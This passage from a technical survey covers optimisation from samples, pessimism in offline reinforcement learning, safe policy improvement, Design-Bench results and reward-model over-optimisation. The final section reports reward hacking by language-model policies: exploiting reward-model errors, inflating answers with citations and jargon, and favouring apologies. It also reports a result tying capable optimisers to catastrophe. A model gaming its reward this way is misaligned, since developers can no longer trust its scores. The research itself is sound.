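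Qian and colleagues argue that recoverability is too strong to hold in practice, and that their condition shows where the surrogate should be accurate. Methods that compare values need accurate values along the search path, and methods that follow gradients need accurate gradients. Qian and colleagues therefore build artificial search paths from recorded data and train a model on them. They describe the connection between the theorems and this method as "motivational rather than a formal implication", because the true path depends on information that the data don't contain. The theorems therefore support training a model for the search, but they don't guarantee anything about a particular data set.

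The condition is not necessary either. On a unit-demand function, the greedy algorithm first evaluates each element alone. Large sampled sets don't reveal the values of the weaker elements, so the surrogate fails the accuracy requirement at the first step. The algorithm still finds the best element if the surrogate estimates that element's value correctly and doesn't overestimate the others. The greedy proof requires only that the surrogate not underestimate the sets that add a member of X\* and not overestimate the sets the algorithm chooses.

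An optimiser that compares only recorded decisions meets the accuracy requirement with no error, because the data contain the true value of each one. For most classes of function, however, it is guaranteed only to find the best of those recorded decisions.

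## Guarantees relative to decisions that the data support

The impossibility theorems compare a decision with the best feasible one, even when the data contain nothing like the best one. Many decision makers would accept a weaker standard. For example, a news editor only has to choose among today's stories, and a hospital may only want a treatment rule that beats its current one. Guarantees relative to such standards are possible even for classes of functions that nobody can optimise from samples.

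### Choosing among sampled candidates

Rosenfeld, Balkanski and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Optimize Combinatorial Functions*, define distributional optimisation from samples. The algorithm receives recorded sets and their values, drawn from a distribution D as before. It then receives a batch T of m new sets from D, without their values, and must choose one of them. For a factor α of at least 1, the algorithm succeeds if

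Pr[f(chosen set) ≥ (1/α) · max{f(S) : S in T}] ≥ 1 − ε

over the draw of T, with probability at least 1 − δ over the recorded data. It must do so for every distribution D and every f in the class, with a number of samples polynomial in n, m, 1/ε and 1/δ.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that an algorithm can choose a candidate within a factor α of the best in a random batch exactly when the class of objectives is PMAC learnable with essentially the same factor. An algorithm can therefore choose among sampled candidates almost perfectly when the objective is a coverage function, although no algorithm can maximise coverage functions over all feasible sets to within any constant factor. The two results are compatible because the valuable group in the coverage construction would almost never appear in a random batch. Chen and colleagues describe choosing among sampled candidates as a weaker variant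 of optimisation from samples.

One direction of the proof is short. Suppose a surrogate g satisfies g(S) ≤ f(S) ≤ α·g(S) for every candidate in the batch. Let Ŝ be the candidate with the highest prediction and S\* the truly best one. Then

f(Ŝ) ≥ g(Ŝ) ≥ g(S\*) ≥ f(S\*)/α.

The surrogate has to be accurate on all m candidates at once, so its failure rate on a single set can be only about ε/m. For some classes this requirement is unavoidable. In the hard example, one set is worth much more than the others, and an algorithm can identify it only if it appeared in the samples. With 500 candidates and ε = δ = 0.05, this takes about 29,000 samples.

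The converse is more surprising, since choices seem to require less information than predictions of value. The proof sets aside some recorded sets as references. To predict the value of a new set S, it pairs S with each reference and has the choosing algorithm pick one of the two. If the algorithm picks S over a reference worth 100, then S is worth at least 100/α. The prediction is the highest of these lower bounds. (The printed formula multiplies by α where it should divide.) The prediction is seldom much too low, because many references have nearly the same value as S and the algorithm is unlikely to pick every one of them over S. If the values span a factor of 1,000 and "nearly the same" means within ten per cent, the proof uses about 300,000 references for ε = δ = 0.05.

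If the recorded sets were still available, an analyst could take the best of them, which would typically be at least as good as the best candidate in a smaller batch. The guarantee is useful when those sets are no longer available. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested such a case, in which a platform must predict which new Twitter hashtags will spread. They represented each hashtag by the first 5 to 15 active users who shared it, and defined its value as the number of people who eventually shared it. They trained on 90 per cent of their 4,155 hashtags.

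The model was a coverage function that gives weight to the early users and to the users who might retweet them. Since the retweet network was known, only the weights had to be learned, and the training rewarded the model for ranking near-best candidates above the rest. It chose more successful hashtags than linear regression, extrapolation of early growth, and adapted versions of two earlier algorithms. Its choices improved steadily as the batch grew from 100 to 500 candidates, while those of most other methods did not. But the test set held only about 400 hashtags, so the larger batches overlapped heavily. The split was also random instead of chronological, so the experiment did not test whether a model trained on one month's hashtags works in the next.

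### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

The data provide much more information about some of the decisions an analyst could choose than about others. Pessimism accounts for this by subtracting an uncertainty penalty from each decision's estimated value and choosing the decision with the highest result.

Let g(x) be the estimated value of decision x, and let u(x) be a penalty large enough that |g(x) − f(x)| ≤ u(x) for every x. Let x̂ maximise g(x) − u(x), and let b be any other decision. Then

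f(x̂) ≥ g(x̂) − u(x̂) ≥ g(b) − u(b) ≥ f(b) − 2u(b).

This is the same argument as for the 2e bound in the first section, except that each decision x has its own error limit u(x) in place of e. The first inequality now holds because g − u never exceeds the true value. The regret against b is therefore at most 2u(b), however uncertain the values of the other decisions are.

Suppose one of 1,000 treatments has 10,000 recorded patients and a true success rate of 60 per cent, while each of the others has one recorded patient and a true success rate of 10 per cent. About 100 of the others will have a perfect record by luck, so an analyst who picks the highest average will choose one of them, with a success rate 50 percentage points below that of the first treatment. A pessimistic analyst subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each average before choosing. A standard penalty that holds for all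 the treatments at once with 95 per cent probability is about 0.02 for the first treatment and 2.3 for each of the others, so the pessimistic analyst chooses the first.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls the greedy analyst's problem "spurious correlation". The error in any one treatment's average is zero in expectation, but the error in the highest average is not, because the same data determine both which treatment is chosen and the error in its average.

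Pessimism would also reject a treatment with one recorded patient even if it were a perfect cure. The bound allows this because 2u(b) for that treatment is 4.6, more than the whole range of outcomes. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the worst-case regret is the same, up to a logarithmic factor, whether the analyst subtracts the penalty, ignores it or adds it. No method is best in every case. Adding the penalty, for example, works best when the data cover the bad options well and the good ones poorly.

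One argument for pessimism is that it needs plenty of data on only one good option, while optimism needs plenty of data on all the worse options. Suppose five of ten options, chosen at random, have a very large number of observations and the other five have one each. Pessimism then has a smaller regret bound than optimism with probability at least 99.6 per cent. This result compares upper bounds on regret, not actual regret, but simulations by Xiao and colleagues showed the same pattern.

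*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) expresses the guarantee in terms of how often the data contain the best action. If a fraction 1/C\* of N records use that action, a pessimistic method has regret of order √(C\*/N), up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 records, one per cent of which use the best action, C\* is 100 and √(C\*/N) is 0.1. No method can improve on this rate when C\* is at least 2.

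When more than half the records use the best action, copying the most common action is far better. If 80 per cent of 100 records use it, the most common action is the wrong one with a probability below one in a billion, whereas √(C\*/N) is still 0.11. But an analyst has to know that the records come from people who usually chose well. Pessimism does not achieve this faster rate by itself in a single choice. It does adapt when there are at least two situations to distinguish. For S situations, its regret is then of order

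√(S(C\* − 1)/N) + S/N,

which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. With 100 situations and 10,000 records, this is 0.01 for perfect expert data and 0.11 when C\* is 2.

### Policies learned from fixed data

In sequential problems, an error at one step affects the values estimated for all earlier steps. Jin and colleagues apply the penalty at every step, working backwards from the last. For each state and action, their algorithm estimates the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty Γ, and keeps the result between zero and the largest reward still obtainable. It then selects the action with the highest result. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* explains, an agent that can still experiment adds a bonus instead, so it visits uncertain states and learns about them.

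If Γ covers the estimation error at every state and action, the regret is at most twice the sum of the penalties that the best policy would meet along its own path, on average. Errors elsewhere don't matter. When rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features, the penalty for a state and action with features φ is proportional to

√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the records. A direction of feature space that occurs in 10,000 records gets about a hundredth of the penalty of one that never occurs. This algorithm is optimal up to factors of the dimension and the horizon. The exponential lower bounds for fixed data described earlier don't apply, because linear transitions guarantee completeness.

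For more general function classes, Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, compare guarantees with and without pessimism. Without it, the data must cover every policy that the algorithm might choose. In a tree with 50 left-or-right steps, some policy then has a coverage coefficient of at least 2⁵⁰, whatever the data. With pessimism, the regret against a policy π is of order

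(V/(1 − γ)) · √(C_π · log(|F||Π|/δ)/N),

where V is the largest possible total reward, C_π measures how well the data cover π, and |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate value functions and policies. If most of the records follow one path through the tree, C_π is close to 1 for that path, and the learned policy is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the path does.

The coefficient C_π is usually unknown, so the algorithm can't calculate a penalty from it. Instead, for each policy, it keeps every value function that fits the data and scores the policy by the lowest return these functions predict. It then picks the policy with the highest score. The class must contain the true value function of every policy, but completeness is necessary only for π.

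How an algorithm applies pessimism also matters. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* warns against acting as if the world with the lowest optimal value were the real one. Suppose the data are consistent with two worlds. In the first, action x is worth 1 and action y is worth 0. In the second, x is worth 0.97 and y is worth 0.99. The second world has the lower optimum, so this rule chooses y, which loses 1 if the first world is the real one. Judging each action by its own worst case leads to x, which loses at most 0.02.

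The same reasoning extends beyond average rewards. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) estimates the whole distribution of outcomes under each policy. For a broad class of risk measures, its bound depends only on the estimation error at the optimal policy. In *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), which concerns learned reward models, the penalty grows as a policy's choices become rarer in the data.

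All of these bounds hold only if the penalty is at least as large as the actual error. In the first section's example of 10,000 options, subtracting 0.1 from every prediction would not change the choice, because the worthless option would still score 0.9 and the others at most 0.41. A penalty based on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty may also be too small. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) describes its penalty as an adjustment within the algorithm that gives a valid lower confidence bound only with a separate calibration result.

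### Improving on the policy already in use

Data usually cover the current policy b better than any other, which makes b a natural baseline. Pessimism guarantees only that the new policy is at most 2u(b) worse than b. Safe policy improvement requires the new policy to be at least as good as b with high probability.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) splits the data in two. One part produces a candidate policy, and the other gives a lower confidence bound on how much the candidate improves on the current policy. The analyst adopts the candidate only if this bound shows an improvement, and otherwise keeps the current policy. The split matters because a candidate tends to look too good on the data that produced it.

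*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) instead proposes changing the policy only where there are enough data. An action that appears in the data fewer than a set number of times in a given state keeps its current probability. Suppose a clinic gives doses A, B and C to 70, 25 and 5 per cent of similar patients, and the records contain too few cases of C. The new policy still gives C to 5 per cent, and gives the other 95 per cent whichever of A and B has the higher estimated value. In small simulated environments, the method was safer than existing algorithms and performed better on average.

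Later work relaxes two of its requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a limit on how much the policy can change, which tightens as uncertainty grows. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proves that a guarantee still holds when the analyst has to estimate the current policy from the records, as is common when people made the decisions.

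*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the formal guarantees need a lot of data for each state and action, and presents the count threshold as a practical alternative. For policies trained in a learned model of the environment, *Deep SPI* (2025) guarantees that the true improvement is at least the improvement in the model minus an error term. This term depends on the model's accuracy under the current policy and on how far the new policy departs from the current one. The bound holds only if no action becomes more than 1/γ times as likely as before. With γ = 0.99, each update can raise an action's probability by only about one per cent of its current value. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) lets the user set a target level of risk, and calibrates the improved policy to that target using held-out data from a safe policy.

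Testing a policy on data recorded under a very different one can be impractical. The standard method, importance sampling, reweights recorded trajectories according to how likely they would be under the new policy. Jiang and Xie show that the number of trajectories needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps in each. If the old policy chose randomly between two actions at each of 20 steps, only about one trajectory in a million would match a given sequence of actions. Running the new policy avoids this problem because every trajectory then comes from that policy.

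### Checking a decision by trial

Suppose a decision is fixed and each independent trial of it gives an outcome between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the average of N trials is off by t or more:

Pr(|average − true mean| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nt²).

Setting both t and the right side to 0.05 gives N = ln(40)/0.005, or about 738. N doesn't depend on the number of input variables or the method that produced the decision, so a policy with 50 variables needs as many trials as one with 50 million.

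Finding a good decision may still be infeasible. In the earlier tree with a single prize, one run is enough to check an endpoint, but no feasible number of runs is likely to find the prize. A trial also measures a decision's value without showing how far it is from the optimum. An average of 0.62 is good evidence that a decision improves on a current policy known to achieve 0.5, but it doesn't show whether some other decision would achieve 0.9.

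A surrogate can help by producing a shortlist, even if nobody trusts its predictions. To estimate ten candidates within 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence in all ten estimates together, an analyst needs about 1,200 trials of each. The candidate with the highest average is then within 0.1 of the best on the list, by the 2e bound. The number of trials per candidate grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so the total grows slightly faster than the length. A thousand candidates would take about 2.1 million trials in total.

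Whether 738 trials are practical depends on what counts as a trial. It may be a single visit to a website, but for a city's traffic plan it may be a week, and 738 weeks is 14 years. Reducing the error from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the number of trials to 18,445. With only 738 trials, rare harms can also go unnoticed. If a treatment kills one patient in a thousand, there is a 48 per cent chance that 738 patients will all survive it.

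Such a death also shows why the decision maker must be able to tolerate a failed trial and return to the previous policy. Jiang and Xie give the potential harm to patients, users and students as a reason to learn from existing records. Some decisions, such as building a dam, cannot be repeated 738 times to measure how often they fail.

The trials must be independent and must represent the conditions in which the decision will apply. Patients treated in one hospital during one winter share staff, equipment and infections, so 738 of them may provide much less information than 738 independent trials would. Pessimism and safe policy improvement also depend on stable conditions, and Jin and colleagues explicitly assume that the data come from the environment in which the policy will operate. Sometimes the decision changes that environment. For example, a new traffic plan may work well in its first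 week and then fail as drivers switch to the roads it cleared.

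## Evidence from optimising learned design scores and reward models

The impossibility theorems concern the worst function in a class, so they do not show how often a learned model leads to a bad decision in practice. Most of the evidence on that question comes from the design of objects such as molecules, materials and robots, and from the training of language models. In both fields, researchers can optimise a learned model and then compare the result with a more trustworthy measure of value.

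### How a search reaches the surrogate's errors

Suppose one variable x describes a design, and the design's true value is 2x − x², which is highest at x = 1. The recorded designs are spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 0.8, and the analyst fits a straight line to them. The best fit is about 1.2x + 0.107, which is within 0.11 of the true value at every recorded design. But the line rises everywhere, so an optimiser that follows its slope moves to the largest x allowed. If that limit is x = 3, the line predicts a value of 3.7 there, but the true value is −3, which is far worse than the 0.96 of the best recorded design.

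A small step beyond the data, to x = 1, would have reached the optimum. Designs close to the recorded ones are safer to predict, but a better design usually lies some distance away. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) describes this conflict as one of the core challenges of designing from fixed data. Leaving the data can help when the objective splits into separate parts. If one recorded robot has the best front legs and another has the best back legs, a surrogate that learns the two effects separately can find the combination, even though nobody has built it.

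The main remedies try to keep the search away from designs that the surrogate overrates. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) changes how the surrogate is trained. During training, the method runs gradient ascent on the surrogate and lowers the predictions for the designs this search reaches, so that the surrogate doesn't overestimate designs just outside the data. In the example above, this would bend the line downwards beyond x = 0.8.

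Generative methods learn to produce designs that have a requested value, rather than to predict a value from a design. The user then requests a value higher than any on record. This approach keeps the output similar to real designs, but Qian and colleagues point out that the model still has to extrapolate, because no design it was trained on has the requested value.

Trajectory methods learn from sequences of recorded designs that lead from poor ones to good ones. Qian and colleagues developed one such method, UGTL, with their idea of accuracy along the optimiser's path in mind. It starts each path at one of the worst 20 per cent of recorded designs. It then chooses each next design from up to 20 nearby ones with scores not much below the best so far, favouring those in the direction in which the average prediction of ten surrogates rises. The more the surrogates' predictions differ, the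 more random the choice. Each path ends after 64 designs, and the method keeps the half of the paths that improved most.

A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, then learns to produce such paths for a given final score. UGTL gives it the first half of a real path and sets the target final score 30 or 50 per cent above the best on record. UGTL keeps the 2,048 resulting designs with the highest predicted scores, sorts them into 128 clusters and returns the best of each.

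### Twenty-five methods on five tasks

Design-Bench is a collection of design problems for comparing such methods. Each problem comes with a fixed data set and an oracle that researchers use only to score the final designs. Qian and colleagues used five of the problems in their comparison of September 2026:

- Ant and D'Kitty ask for the size, position and orientation of a simulated robot's limbs. The oracle is a physics simulation.
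- Superconductor asks for a chemical formula with a high critical temperature, the temperature below which the material superconducts. The oracle is a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees.
- TF-Bind-8 and TF-Bind-10 ask for a DNA sequence of 8 or 10 letters that binds strongly to a particular protein. The oracle looks up the measured value, which is available for every possible sequence.

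On the benchmark's scale, the worst design in the full data set scores 0 and the best scores 1. The methods see only part of this data set. Each method proposed 128 designs and was scored on its best one. The table gives averages over eight runs.

| Task | Variables | Recorded designs | Best recorded | Gradient ascent | Conservative surrogate | UGTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 60 | 10,004 | 0.565 | 0.273 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
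| D'Kitty | 56 | 10,004 | 0.884 | 0.853 | 0.949 | 0.955 |
| Superconductor | 86 | 17,014 | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.460 | 0.535 |
| TF-Bind-8 | 8 | 32,898 | 0.439 | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| TF-Bind-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 0.467 | 0.646 | 0.644 | 0.674 |

UGTL had the best average rank, 3.1 out of 25. A surrogate trained to rank designs instead of predicting their values came second, at 4.8. UGTL beat the best recorded design on every task, by 0.07 on D'Kitty, 0.14 on Superconductor, 0.21 on TF-Bind-10, 0.39 on Ant and 0.52 on TF-Bind-8. *Guided Trajectory Generation with Diffusion Models for Offline Model-based Optimization* (2024) gives a maximum of 185 for Superconductor, so the gain on that task is from about 74 to 99 kelvins if the minimum is near zero.

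Plain gradient ascent on a surrogate did worse than the best recorded design on both robot tasks. On Ant, the best robot in the data scored twice as high. Using several surrogates hardly helped. The score was 0.306 when the search followed their average prediction and 0.282 when it followed the lowest. On the other three tasks, gradient ascent clearly beat the best recorded design and did slightly better than the conservative surrogate. On TF-Bind-8 it even beat UGTL. The data for that task contain half of all possible sequences, so the search can't go far from them.

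Across 25 methods and five tasks, a method's average score was below that of the best recorded design in 17 of 125 cases, seven each on Ant and D'Kitty and three on Superconductor. A method's success on one task is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search, had by far the highest average on Ant, 1.71, with a standard deviation of 0.75 between runs, but its average on D'Kitty was below that of the best recorded design.

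These figures favour the methods because they count only the best of 128 proposals. If each proposal had an independent 5 per cent chance of being good, at least one of the 128 would be good 99.9 per cent of the time, but someone who could build only one would fail 95 per cent of the time. The small differences between the leading methods are also weak evidence that one is better than another. On TF-Bind-10, UGTL scored 0.674 and a much older method 0.673, with standard deviations of 0.044 and 0.074. Qian and colleagues ran four of the 24 rival methods themselves and took the results for the other 20 from *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024).

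The oracles have weaknesses too. A random forest predicts averages of values it has seen, so even an absurd chemical formula gets an ordinary score, and the benchmark can't show how badly such a design would fail in a laboratory. *Overconfident Oracles* (2025) points out that Design-Bench publishes the code for training its learned oracles but not the trained oracles, so each study trains its own and comparisons between studies may be unreliable. *Generative Refinement for Low-Budget Black-Box Optimization* (2026) argues that three of the tasks are biased because their data come from an evolutionary search, which covers some regions densely and others sparsely.

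Recent comparisons on Design-Bench usually leave out three of its original eight tasks: the only drug-discovery task, because nearly all methods score the same on it; a robot-control task with 5,126 variables, because its implementation is faulty; and a search for good neural network designs, because scoring the proposals takes too much computation. The remaining five tasks have at most 86 variables, so they provide little evidence about the high dimensions where the theorems apply most strongly.

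### When a small reward error bounds the loss

The same problem arises with language models, because developers often train them with a learned reward model. People compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the developer then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. A simpler method, best-of-N, leaves the language model unchanged, generates N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest predicted reward.

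Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse when a small error in the reward model guarantees a good response. Write r(y) for the true reward of response y to a given prompt, r̂(y) for the predicted reward, and π₀(y) for the probability that the original language model gives this response. They measure the error of the reward model by

ε² = E[(r̂(y) − r(y))²], for y from π₀.

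This is an average over the original model's own responses, which developers can estimate and reduce. A new policy π gives different responses, and its departure from the original is measured by

C_π = E[π(y)/π₀(y)], for y from π.

If π makes certain responses 100 times as likely as before and never gives any others, C_π is 100. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then bounds the reward model's average error on the new policy's responses:

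E|r̂(y) − r(y)| ≤ ε√C_π, for y from π.

Suppose the developer considers only policies with C_π of at most c and picks the one with the highest average predicted reward. By the 2e bound from the first section, the chosen policy's regret against any other policy in this group is at most 2ε√c. A small error on the training distribution therefore keeps the regret small as long as the new policy doesn't depart too far from the original. No method can avoid the dependence on c. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method and any c of at least 16 (up to the largest possible C_π), there is a problem in which the method's regret against some policy with C_π ≤ c is at least ε√c/4.

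Suppose there is no such limit, and one per cent of a language model's responses are good, with a reward of 0.9, while nearly all the others are ordinary, with a reward of 0.5. The reward model predicts all of these rewards correctly. But one response in 10,000 is flawed, and the reward model predicts a reward of 1 for it when the true reward is 0. The mean squared error is then 1/10,000, so ε is 0.01.

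With best-of-N, the average true reward is 0.54 at N = 10 and 0.75 at N = 100, because larger batches are more likely to contain a good response. It peaks at about 0.86 near N = 400. Larger batches are also more likely to contain a flawed response, which best-of-N always selects. The average true reward therefore falls to 0.33 at N = 10,000 and almost 0 at N = 100,000, while the predicted reward rises to 1.

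In this example, a policy that gives only good responses has a C_π of 100. If the developer sets the limit c to 100, the bound on the regret is 0.2. This limit excludes any policy that gives flawed responses more than 10 per cent of the time, because its C_π would be above 100. A policy that gives only flawed responses has a C_π of 10,000, and the bound at that value is 2, which guarantees nothing.

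Best-of-N has only one setting, N, and raising it increases both the chance of finding a good response and the exposure to the reward model's errors. Huang and colleagues prove that even with the best choice of N, its regret can be of order ε^(2/3), whereas a method based on pessimism achieves order ε. At ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring other factors. They also tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using an imperfect reward model and several language models. As N grew, accuracy rose and then fell with best-of-N, but rose and then stayed roughly level with the pessimistic method.

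### Measurements of over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when further optimisation of a reward model lowers the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements of it. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the "gold" reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a GPT-3 language model against the proxies and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

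The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues expressed the gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's responses depart from the original model's. For best-of-N, the gain in gold reward closely followed

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. They chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

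The formula implies that the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For best-of-N, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which grows slowly with N. If the gain peaks at N = 19, for example, it reaches zero at about N = 8,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d in the formula.

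Larger proxies and more data raised the peak gold reward, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalising the KL divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same kind of curve in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

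Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the peak depends on the amount of data, which the experiments above did not show. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the N at which best-of-N gave the highest gold reward.

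The peak grew linearly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation for the smallest proxy, and log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the data for that proxy don't distinguish the two. The square root fitted significantly better for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. Under both formulas, each further improvement requires far more data than the last.

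Aouad and colleagues derive the square root from a simple model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. The gain over a random response is therefore at most the expected lead of the best of 2M normal variables over their average, which is no more than

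σ√(2 ln(1 + 2M)).

The limit is about 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37 per cent. Doubling the limit from 3.8σ would take about a trillion comparisons, because the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the square of the gain. The formula's close fit does not prove that the explanation is right, because real reward models also learn about responses that nobody compared, which the model behind the formula rules out. The measured peaks are also optimistic, because the researchers used the gold model to find the best N, and a developer has no such model.

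More recent experiments have found the same pattern with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. In a run on medical questions, the true score rose to 31.2 per cent at about step 240 of training, then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72 per cent. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points, which puts the final true score at about 28 per cent. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

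Over-optimisation can also begin almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a run in which a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 per cent at step 15 to 33 per cent at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. On a set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that the original model had got right, and corrected only four of the original's errors. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

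The error that a policy exploits can be simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

### Rare constructions and common errors

The hidden groups and masks in the impossibility proofs do not resemble a robot's limbs or an answer to a medical question, so it is reasonable to expect such objectives to be rare in practice. Some of the evidence supports this. In 107 of the 125 Design-Bench cases, the best of the 128 proposals was better on average than anything in the data. In the reward-model experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Aouad and colleagues, optimisation improved the true reward before it did any harm.

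A harmful error doesn't have to be common, because the optimiser searches for it, as in the best-of-N example above. The damage depends on the kind of error. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and independent of the true reward, with the same variance as the reward. Selecting for a high prediction then selects equally for high reward and high error, so on average half of the predicted gain is real. More optimisation never makes the result worse in this case. Gao and colleagues note that the fall they measured must therefore come from another kind of error.

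Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine reward models whose errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose the original model gives a certain worthless response once in 10¹² times, and the reward model scores it at a million. A policy that gives this response once in 10,000 times gains 100 in average predicted reward, though its other responses are no better than before. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.002, so a penalty on KL divergence doesn't prevent this. If the errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward, however, relaxing the penalty can raise the true reward without limit.

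Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that were mostly consistent with light tails. A search for extreme inputs to one of them found none that a policy could exploit for a large gain in reward at a small KL divergence. If a policy used the best of these inputs in one per cent of its responses, its average reward would rise by only about 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. This is evidence against the most extreme failure for these two models. But Kwa and colleagues' positive result requires errors to be independent of the true reward, and they think real errors probably are not. For example, a reward model may prefer apologies, but a response that apologises instead of answering is usually worse.

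The severity of failures may also depend on how strong the optimiser is. Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on a flawed objective without doing what its designers wanted. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known examples are benign. But they prove that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results. If those conditions hold, the mild failures of weak optimisers are poor evidence of how badly strong ones could fail.

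These experiments are more relevant to the choice of method than to the impossibility theorems. In the coverage construction, the samples don't identify the valuable group, so every method fails. On Ant, gradient ascent scored 0.273 and UGTL scored 0.958 using the same 10,004 designs. The data were evidently good enough for a much better decision, and the loss came from how gradient ascent used its surrogate. In the best-of-N experiments, stopping at the right N would have avoided the decline, but the peak would still have grown slowly with more data.

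The DNA tasks come closer to a test of the theorems because the value of every sequence is known, so a score of 1 is the true optimum. On TF-Bind-8, the best method averaged 0.985. On TF-Bind-10, where the data cover about 5 per cent of the sequences, no method averaged more than 0.674. Either the data don't contain enough information to find a much better sequence, or they do and none of the 25 methods extracts it. Testing more methods could settle this only if one of them found a much better sequence, which would show that the data were sufficient.
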